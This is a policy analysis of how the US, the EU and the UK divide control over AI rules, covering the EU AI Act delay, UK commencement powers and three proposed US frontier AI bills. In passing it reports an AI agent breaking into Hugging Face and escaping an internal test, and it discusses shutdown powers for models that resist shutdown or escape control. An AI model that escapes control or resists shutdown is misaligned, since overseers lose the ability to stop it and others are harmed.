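The case for a single national rule starts with cost. A company that serves the whole country has to follow the strictest state law or build different versions of its AI model. A large state can effectively set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that preempting state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and doesn't measure the cost of complying with state laws.

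Trump's order emphasizes the burden on start-ups. That is a reasonable concern about laws on hiring software or chatbots, which thousands of small companies build. It is much less persuasive for laws on frontier models, because few start-ups can afford to train the largest models.

Supporters of state authority reply that Congress has not passed a general AI law, so removing state laws now would mostly leave nothing in their place. States can also try different approaches and correct mistakes, as Colorado did before its Act took effect. Federal officials may be no more consistent than states, as the Fable letter showed.

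State laws on frontier AI were fairly similar at first because New York moved its law towards California's, but the patchwork is getting more complicated. According to Ya Libnan's repost, Illinois requires an annual outside report on whether developers follow their own safety plans, while a Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models every four months. A developer could reasonably prefer one demanding federal test to several overlapping state ones. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as a planned rewrite of the leading House bill would.

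In November 2026 Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. Once the winners take office, the White House will have fewer friendly governors to ask for help stopping a bill, and it can expect more lawsuits if Commerce ever publishes its list.

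## Who can delay AI rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

Unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, the European Union has a general AI law in force. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software, and regulates general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and helps carry them out. To pass a law, it needs the approval of the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote. The Commission can't pause a law alone, so in 2026 it had to ask Parliament and the Council to postpone much of the AI Act. The postponement took effect six days before many of the duties were due to start.

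### What the Commission can change alone

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law can let the Commission add to or amend the law's "non-essential" parts. The Commission does this through delegated acts, the closest European equivalent of an American agency's binding rules. In the AI Act, Parliament and the Council gave the Commission this power over, among other things, the list of high-risk uses, the paperwork developers must keep and the criteria for identifying the riskiest general-purpose models.

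The European Commission's *Article 97*, an official copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. One objection is enough to stop the act.
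4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The European Parliament and the Council can accept or reject a delegated act but cannot amend it. Under the treaty, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council, so absences and abstentions help the Commission.

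Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though existing delegated acts stay in force. Otherwise, most of these powers last until mid-2029 and then renew for five years unless either opposes renewal. The Commission cannot veto a revocation, whereas the US Congress normally has to pass a law, which the president can veto, to take power back from an agency.

### The computation threshold

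The Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend that figure by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the technology.

The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The largest computing cluster exempt from the 2024 American reporting proposal could in theory perform that much computation in about 28 hours. A computation threshold can also miss capable models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with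 less computation, according to a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons.

An internal Commission note listed a review of the Article 51 threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July, still has the old figure.

If the Commission adopted an act on 1 February 2027 raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, Parliament and the Council would have until 1 May to object, or until 1 August if either wanted more time. If neither objected, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would no longer fall under the presumption. The developer might still face the stricter duties, because the Commission could designate the model based on its capabilities, but the Commission would have to make that decision separately for each model.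 Revoking the Commission's power in advance would prevent the increase, but also any later update by delegated act.

It would be hard to force the Commission to update the threshold, because "when necessary" sets no date. Courts can do more when a law has a deadline. The Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to define which chemicals disrupt hormones. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law and rejected its argument that it first needed to assess the impact. The Commission still took until 2017 to finish.

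The Commission also has less prominent tools. Implementing acts set uniform details for applying a law, and a committee of national officials can usually block them. Guidelines, like American guidance, don't bind courts, but companies rely on them, so delays cause problems. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*.

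Codes of practice are voluntary, but they matter a great deal for frontier developers. Companies that follow an official technical standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice instead. Following the code creates no such presumption, and the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate. The Commission therefore has more control over the details for frontier models than for high-risk systems.

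### Why delaying the Act took a new law

The duties for high-risk AI systems depend heavily on technical standards, which turn broad requirements such as "accuracy" into criteria an engineer can check. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August. Many governments were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties.

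The Commission needed an amending law to delay the AI Act's duties, because Article 113 sets their starting dates and none of the Commission's delegated powers covers those dates. The US Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Commission could not do the same with the AI Act because national authorities enforce most of its duties.

The European Commission proposed a delay, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The duties for high-risk AI systems would have started six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were ready, or in December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Commission could therefore have chosen the start dates within those limits. Parliament and the Council kept the final dates but removed the Commission's choice. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses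 that the dates no longer depend on the standards and advises companies not to expect another extension.

Parliament approved the text in June 2026 and the Council did so on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

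| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
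| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

For some products, the delay amounts to an exemption. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, its developer does not have to comply unless the design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

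The Omnibus also gave the Commission power to relax the Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that limit specific high-risk duties where product safety law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection, but it makes the initial judgement about what counts as equal.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start date doesn't change those demands. The standards could also be late again, in which case the Commission would need another law. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

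The Omnibus did not change the starting date for the rules on general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Because only the Commission enforces these rules, it can enforce them slowly without anyone's approval. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Campaign groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, fines and even removal from the market follow where necessary. The Act says only that the Commission "may" take these steps, so it would be difficult to force it to act through the courts.

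### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Commission has its own central reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts. The board examines the impact assessments that departments write for major proposals, checking whether they define the problem, compare alternatives and support their estimates. After a negative opinion, the department normally has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion, the commissioners have to decide whether to go ahead with the proposal.

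The AI Act's impact assessment failed its first review in December 2020. The department responsible rewrote it and received a positive opinion in March 2021, and the Commission proposed the law a month later.

The Board reviews only the analysis and, unlike OIRA, doesn't negotiate the legal text. It is also more open than OIRA, because it publishes its opinions once the Commission has adopted a proposal, while OIRA often records only that it cleared a draft "with changes".

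But the Board reviews only proposals that have an impact assessment. The Commission didn't prepare a full one for the Digital Omnibus, arguing that the changes were targeted, so the Board never reviewed the delay. The Board didn't review the chapter on general-purpose models either, because Parliament and the Council added it after the Commission made its proposal.

### British laws that never start

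British ministers normally have a majority in the House of Commons, so they can usually get Parliament to change a law they dislike. They can often delay a law without asking Parliament, because many Acts provide that some sections will start "on such day as the Secretary of State may by order appoint". Those sections come into force only when the minister signs a commencement order. Leigh (1995), in *The Prerogative, Legislative Power, and the Democratic Deficit*, notes that Parliament could set a date itself, but that the open wording is more common. This wording gives the government time to prepare, and it also lets a minister leave a law dormant.

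The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited this power in *R v Secretary of State, ex parte Fire Brigades Union* (1995). Since 1964 the government had compensated victims of violent crime under the royal prerogative, the powers ministers use in the Crown's name without a statute. It calculated each payment much as a court would, including lost earnings. Parliament wrote this scheme into the Criminal Justice Act 1988 but left the starting date to the Home Secretary, who never set one.

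In December 1993 the government announced that the statutory scheme would "not now be implemented". It planned instead to pay a fixed sum for each type of injury, which it expected to halve the annual cost by 2000. Trade unions whose members often faced violence at work sued the government.

The law lords ruled against the Home Secretary by three to two. They held that he had no enforceable duty to start the 1988 scheme, because a court that ordered him to would come too close to legislating. But Parliament had given him the power so that he could bring the scheme into force when appropriate, so he had to keep considering when to do so. He couldn't give up that power by setting up a permanent scheme that conflicted with the statute. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that a minister can't create an obstacle and then use it as his reason for not bringing the law into force.

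Lord Keith, in dissent, thought the minister owed this duty to Parliament, not to the public, and called the unions' request an "unwarrantable intrusion" into politics. Leigh supports the result but not the reasoning. He would have stopped ministers from using prerogative powers to bypass a statute that Parliament had passed, even if it was not yet in force. A government that changed its mind would then have to seek a repeal. That would be a clearer rule, because a minister can easily claim to be keeping something under review. The government went back to Parliament, which passed a new statute with fixed payments later in 1995.

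If Parliament passed a frontier AI Act with the same kind of commencement clause, a minister who disliked its testing duty could probably delay bringing it into force for years. Announcing that the duty would never start, or setting up a permanent voluntary scheme that conflicted with it, would be legally riskier. Even an announcement may have few consequences. In 2019 ministers abandoned the age checks that Parliament had approved two years earlier for pornography websites, and Parliament eventually replaced them in the Online Safety Act 2023.

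### Amending powers and AI trials

Some British statutes let ministers amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Lawyers call these "Henry VIII powers". Depending on the statute, the regulation either needs the approval of both Houses or stands unless one of them rejects it. Parliament normally can't amend these regulations and very rarely rejects them.

UK courts can quash a regulation that goes beyond the minister's power, but they can't quash an Act of Parliament. In 2016 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a minister could not use an amending power to deny civil legal aid to most people who failed a residence test. Parliament had let him change which legal services the scheme covered, but he had tried to exclude a group of people.

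The UK government is seeking wider powers through the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in May 2026 in the King's Speech, the list of laws it plans to introduce. The bill would let departments revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome, according to Bacudo's *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (2026). It would also create sandbox powers across the economy, so that companies could test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions (DLA Piper, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). This might work like the "AI Growth Lab" the government proposed in October 2025, in which ministers would relax or switch off particular rules for a limited time while officials supervised the trial.

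British ministers need a statute to suspend a law, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids the Crown to do so without Parliament's consent. A minister could not lawfully suspend an Act with a press release like the Commerce Department's, but with a broad sandbox power she could do something similar for selected companies. The importance of that power will depend on whether Parliament has to approve each trial, how long a trial can last and which rules ministers may never suspend.

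The UK has very few rules on frontier AI that anyone could suspend. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill. In a January 2026 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. That approach leaves regulation mostly to existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance.

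In July, a minister answered a question in the House of Lords about AI legislation by pointing to the growth bill and the AI Security Institute, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

### Pressure on independent regulators

Parliament made regulators such as the Competition and Markets Authority independent, so ministers generally can't decide their cases. Ministers can send a "strategic steer", a published statement of what they want a regulator to prioritise. In their 2025 steer, they asked the competition authority to do more for growth and investment. A steer doesn't bind the authority, but its leaders know that ministers control appointments. That January, ministers had replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with a former head of Amazon's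 British business. They now plan a separate bill to change how the authority makes decisions, according to SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

Ministers have a stronger power over Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. They can direct it to change a draft code of practice for exceptional reasons such as national security or public safety. They would probably want a similar power over any future AI regulator.

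### Compared with the United States

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a rule before adoption? | The president, through a freeze, OIRA or pressure on officials | The Commission, by not proposing it; Parliament or the Council, by rejecting it | The minister, by not making the regulation; Parliament, by rejecting it |
| Who can delay it afterwards? | The agency, usually after public comment; in practice also through non-enforcement | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal; the Commission alone only where the law lets it | The minister, if the law has not started or gives her an amending power; otherwise Parliament |
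| Who can dismiss the regulator? | The president, for department heads and probably most commissioners | The Commission's president, for a commissioner; Parliament, for the whole Commission | Ministers, within limits that vary by regulator |

The Commission has the most power before a law is passed. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Once Parliament and the Council have passed a law, the Commission needs their votes to change anything important. The Omnibus took eight months, during which companies had to prepare for the August 2026 deadline without knowing whether it would be postponed. The Commerce Department acted much more quickly on the AI Diffusion Rule by issuing a press release, but companies can rely on the European delay.

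The AI Office, which supervises frontier developers' models in the European Union, is less independent than its legal protections might suggest, because it is part of the Commission. National governments can't dismiss its staff, and EU treaty law forbids commissioners to take instructions from governments. Parliament can remove the whole Commission with two-thirds of the votes cast, but it can't remove a single commissioner. However, the commissioners who decide whether to fine OpenAI or Anthropic are politicians who also negotiate with Washington over trade.

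## How would proposed frontier AI laws divide control over the rules?

Congress could decide by statute who controls frontier AI policy, so that presidents and agencies no longer had to stretch older laws. Two House bills and a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, all from 2026, would do this in different ways. All three would give the main powers to cabinet departments, whose secretaries presidents could dismiss at will long before *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president's influence would therefore depend on what Congress left for those departments to decide.

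### The three texts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft from June. According to Trahan's office, that draft gave oversight to CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre. The July bill instead creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

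Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that one co-sponsor wanted a committee vote in September, but none seems to have taken place. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill but had not published the text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the rewrite would widen incident reporting and add audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

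Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills expire.

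Nobody has introduced Anthropic's text as a bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme and writes the rules? | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA | Commerce, which also registers outside evaluators |
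| Deadline for rules | 180 days | 90 days, then every year | Baker Botts mentions none |
| What is fixed in the statute? | Safety plans, yearly compliance audits, public reports on new models | The emergency power and starting definitions of who is covered | Testing, safety plans, public reports, incident reports, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection |
| Who can stop a model? | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
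| On what grounds? | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened | A near-term risk of about the same size as in the FRONTIER Act |
| Must a court approve first? | No | No | Yes |
| Does state law survive? | Not new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports; the November rewrite would keep stricter state laws | Yes, apart from laws that would make companies' filings public | Not some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

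### Duties that don't need a rule

A president has the least control over a duty that Congress imposes directly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer has a year from enactment to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must then follow the plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous three years. These duties apply even if the Under Secretary never issues a rule.

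The plan could still be weak. Developers choose their own risk thresholds, and the Under Secretary's rules are supposed to supply minimum requirements. A president who disliked the Act could have her set them low.

He could do more damage to the outside assessments that the bill requires for the very largest developers. The yearly audit only checks whether a company follows its own plan, while an assessor would judge whether the plan is good enough. This duty starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with room for a client, so it would never start if she licensed none. She could easily justify refusing a license, because she has to find "every element" of an applicant's methods adequate.

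If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 December. If the Under Secretary met that deadline and licensed the first assessor on 1 March 2028, developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire one, almost six weeks into a new president's term. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if new technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete, which is easy to claim in AI.

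The July text sets no start date for its ban on state duties, so the ban would apply on enactment, a year before the main federal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier statutes as the ban's targets. For at least a year, developers could be subject to neither those state duties nor the main federal ones. Congress could close the gap by letting state laws stand until the matching federal duty begins.

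Trahan's rewrite would fix much of this by overriding only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. But Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If the Under Secretary decided, a president could use her to strike down strict state laws one at a time. If courts decided, the decision would be more independent, but a developer could wait years to learn which audit it had to pass.

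### What happens if Homeland Security misses its 90 days?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue a rule requiring certain companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Both duties depend on that rule, so companies would have neither if the department missed its deadline for issuing it.

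The emergency power would still exist, because the bill itself defines who is covered until the department updates the definitions. On day 91 the Secretary could order a company to switch off a model that had caused an incident, but the company might have no tested way to do it, which is the problem the bill is meant to solve.

Even a willing department would struggle to meet either deadline. At OIRA's usual pace, two reviews and a 30-day comment period take about 180 days. That is twice the time the Kill Switch Act allows and all the time the FRONTIER Act allows, leaving none for writing the rule. The department could try to issue an interim rule and take comments afterwards, citing the deadline as good cause, but courts don't always accept that reason.

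A department that didn't want to write the rules could wait to be sued. The companies that would have to build the shutdown systems have no reason to sue over the delay, and other people would have to show that it had injured them. A judge who agreed with them would probably order a timetable for the rules.

Congress can avoid most of this by writing a default rule that takes effect if the agency does nothing. Here it could require covered companies to be able to shut their systems down from day 91, and let the department add detail later. Congress used harsher defaults in its 1984 hazardous waste law, which banned burying many wastes from set dates unless EPA had issued treatment standards by then. This gave waste companies a strong reason to want EPA to finish the standards.

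The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the toughest default of the current AI bills. Crowell & Moring report that it would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public. Developers that normally resist regulation would therefore have a strong incentive to support creating the agency.

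A president can get around a default by having the agency issue a weak rule just before the default takes effect, or by announcing that nobody will enforce the default. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the president could end the pause by quickly creating an agency that did little more than meet the statute's minimum requirements.

If computing prices fell and the Secretary did nothing, the Kill Switch Act would cover fewer systems. It covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, so a model that needs $150 million of computing today would no longer count if prices halved. The Secretary has to update the definitions every year and could deliberately narrow them, though he would have to consider factors such as national security.

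The FRONTIER Act has the opposite default. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the Under Secretary can raise but not lower. If she did nothing, the Act would probably cover more models as companies used more computing power. She could exempt many of them by raising the threshold, but she would have to show that the exempted models posed no catastrophic risk. Only Congress could extend the Act to a dangerous model trained with less computation.

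### Appointments, quorums and votes

Congress can no longer reliably protect the head of a regulator with binding powers from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to limit a president's control after *Slaughter*, including Senate confirmation and rules on how a commission votes. It warns that such procedures may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. If Congress required confirmation, senators could reject a nominee who opposed the Act or demand promises from one who supported it. But a president could leave the job empty or fill it for months with an acting official, and confirmation would not stop the president from dismissing an official later.

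Voting rules only work in an agency run by a commission, and none of the three main proposals includes a commission. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, which could have one. If the commission had five members, no more than three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party could not pass a rule without at least one vote from outside the party.

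Requiring four votes as a safeguard could help a president who wants no rules at all. He could fire the two members from the other party and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three could never reach four votes. A quorum of four would have the same effect.

Congress would do better to require four votes only for weakening or repealing a rule. If the president then fired the two opponents, his three allies could not undo the existing rules until the Senate confirmed another member. Congress would have to specify four votes rather than four-fifths of the sitting members, because the three allies would be the only sitting members and could meet a four-fifths threshold by themselves. They could still decline to enforce the rules.

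### Findings and lawsuits

Congress can also require an official to justify a decision before it takes effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can stop a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. To extend the stop for 90 days, the Secretary must issue a written finding with facts and reasons, and must issue a new one for each renewal. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary has to prove the case for the stop.

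These requirements are weaker than they look. The Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment for the written finding only if he has already published methods for making one. If he never publishes any, he can rely on a written explanation instead. A 45-day order doesn't require an assessment.

Except on constitutional grounds, courts can't review the president's first order until he issues the longer one. If he lets the first order lapse instead, they may never review it. He can't stop the same activity again unless the facts have materially changed, but one order may be enough for a president who wants concessions from a company.

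The FRONTIER Act lets developers sue if the government stops a model without following these steps, but it doesn't let the public sue a developer that ignores its duties or a Secretary who ignores a danger. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations.

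State attorneys general are the main substitute if the Justice Department does not enforce the Act. They could seek up to $1 million a day for each violation. However, only those who have "opted in" can sue, and they opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue. If she issued none, a developer could argue that no state had the right to sue.

The federal government could also take over a state's case. If a developer went 200 days without publishing its plan, California could seek up to $200 million. The US attorney general could then file his own suit over the same violations, which would put California's on hold. If he settled for $2 million and the court entered a binding judgment, California would probably get nothing more. Congress could prevent this by letting both cases continue.

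It could also let private citizens enforce the Act, as they can under the Clean Air Act, though they would still have to show a concrete injury. After *Slaughter*, a president's lawyers might also argue that private enforcers were using executive power outside his control.

### If Commerce declines to ask a judge

Under the Anthropic draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before anyone could halt a model. This requirement is the strongest protection in the three texts against a president who wants to punish a company or who misunderstands a technical report. It also serves the interests of Anthropic, which had two models go offline in June because of a letter from Commerce.

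But a judge can't start a case. An outside evaluator that found a model could help someone release a biological weapon would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Even if Commerce then did nothing, the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending the model. A president who wanted to protect the developer would only have to tell the Secretary not to file a case.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its assessors must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but he only has to consider the referral. Congress could require him to act or explain his refusal to Congress within, say, three days. It could also let a state attorney general go directly to the judge, though a hostile administration could still withhold the classified evidence that a state would need to win.

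### The Fable letter under each proposal

If the FRONTIER Act had governed the controls the government imposed on Anthropic in June, the Secretary would have had to decide that Fable posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws would have mattered, because the Act's definition covers only help with weapons that is "not publicly available". The Secretary would also have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he found the danger too urgent. The actual letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The controls ended after 18 days, within the 45 days that a court could not have reviewed under the Act.

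The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used another route would fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. But the limit depends on the reason the government gives. The real letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could write a similar one without mentioning a catastrophe. A judge would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the true one.

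The Kill Switch Act would not have authorised the shutdown, because no "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary can act only after such an incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown, escaping control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. However, the Act doesn't restrict export controls, so Commerce could still have sent the same letter.

The bill might not have helped with the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test was no longer "controlled" once the agent got out, but the model would still have fallen outside the bill because it was unreleased.

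Once the Secretary of Homeland Security has an incident to act on, he faces fewer limits than the Secretary of Commerce would. His order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, and if he doesn't answer in five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, but it stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it wanted both. As written, the FRONTIER Act would stop Homeland Security from halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The department might still be able to respond to incidents that had already ended.

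### Should the president control an AI regulator?

The main argument for presidential control is accountability, which both Chief Justice Roberts and Elena Kagan have relied on. If a regulator lets a dangerous model through, people can vote against the president who appointed its head, but they have no vote over a commissioner with a seven-year term.

This works better for a visible disaster than for the decisions that might prevent one, because few voters will hear that an Under Secretary did not license any assessors. Voters also elected the many Congresses and presidents that accepted independent agencies, a history Justice Sotomayor stressed in her *Slaughter* dissent.

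Speed and coordination are better arguments for presidential control. A president can make Commerce, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies share what they know within hours. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have a "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A five-member commission that had to debate a draft order would respond poorly to a model that was attacking hospitals. Supporters of court approval can fairly reply that judges issue temporary orders in a few hours when they have to.

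The White House opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the White House prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards in its March framework. Those regulators know their own fields, such as medicine or finance, but it is less clear which of them would assess a general-purpose model that could help with either a cyberattack or a virus.

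People who want to insulate a regulator from presidential control usually start by arguing that the job requires expertise. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and her group wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Whether an audit has found a dangerous capability is a question of fact, and a president has no special insight into it. But a president needs good experts too, and Congress can require an agency to use them without making its head independent.

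Companies need rules that last longer than Biden's AI order did, but a detailed statute would probably give developers more stability than an independent regulator with broad discretion. Independent commissions also change course when their majorities change, which weakens the argument that they provide stability. The Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, all while its members were still generally assumed to have some protection from dismissal.

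The best argument for insulation is that it resists lobbying. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shows why Congress has to regulate the industry. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang after he resigned in November. They also cite a New York Times account of a Commerce investigation into suspected smuggling by one of Nvidia's customers. Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. The department says it followed proper procedure.

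One reply, from Kagan's old article, is that a president answers to the whole country and so may resist narrow interests better than an obscure official can. Companies also lobby commissions and often hire their staff. But AI is an unusual case because Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market. A president who takes credit for share prices has his own reasons to be lenient with the largest developers.

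The case for presidential control is stronger for some decisions than for others. A president has a good claim to control emergency orders, because they have to be fast and people will notice them. He has a much weaker claim to decide what an assessor should test for or whether a result is good enough. Congress could give the emergency power to a secretary and write more of the testing requirements into the statute, with defaults that apply if the agency stalls. But the requirements would then go out of date faster, as the European computation threshold has.

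Congress could also set up a separate body to test models and publish the results, without any power over companies. It could probably still protect that body's members from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act would give a small role of this kind to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The office would report every year on the market for assessors, so Congress would at least find out if Commerce had licensed none.

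### Votes and the veto

When Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, they will be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end a Senate filibuster. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

Any limit on the president's control therefore probably needs his signature. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry and has encouraged "self-policing". He might still sign a bill that gave him something he wanted, such as the override of state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which the White House requested from Congress in March. The July FRONTIER Act offered him much of that. Trahan's rewrite offers less because the strictest state laws would survive.

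Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also leave states free to go further. He becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January and has said he would reject a federal standard that barred states from setting stricter rules. The technology industry may object. Matt Schruers, who runs a tech trade group, argued on 1 December that companies need one standard across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked the idea of blocking state laws for even three years, as the June draft would have done. The July text would block them with no time limit.

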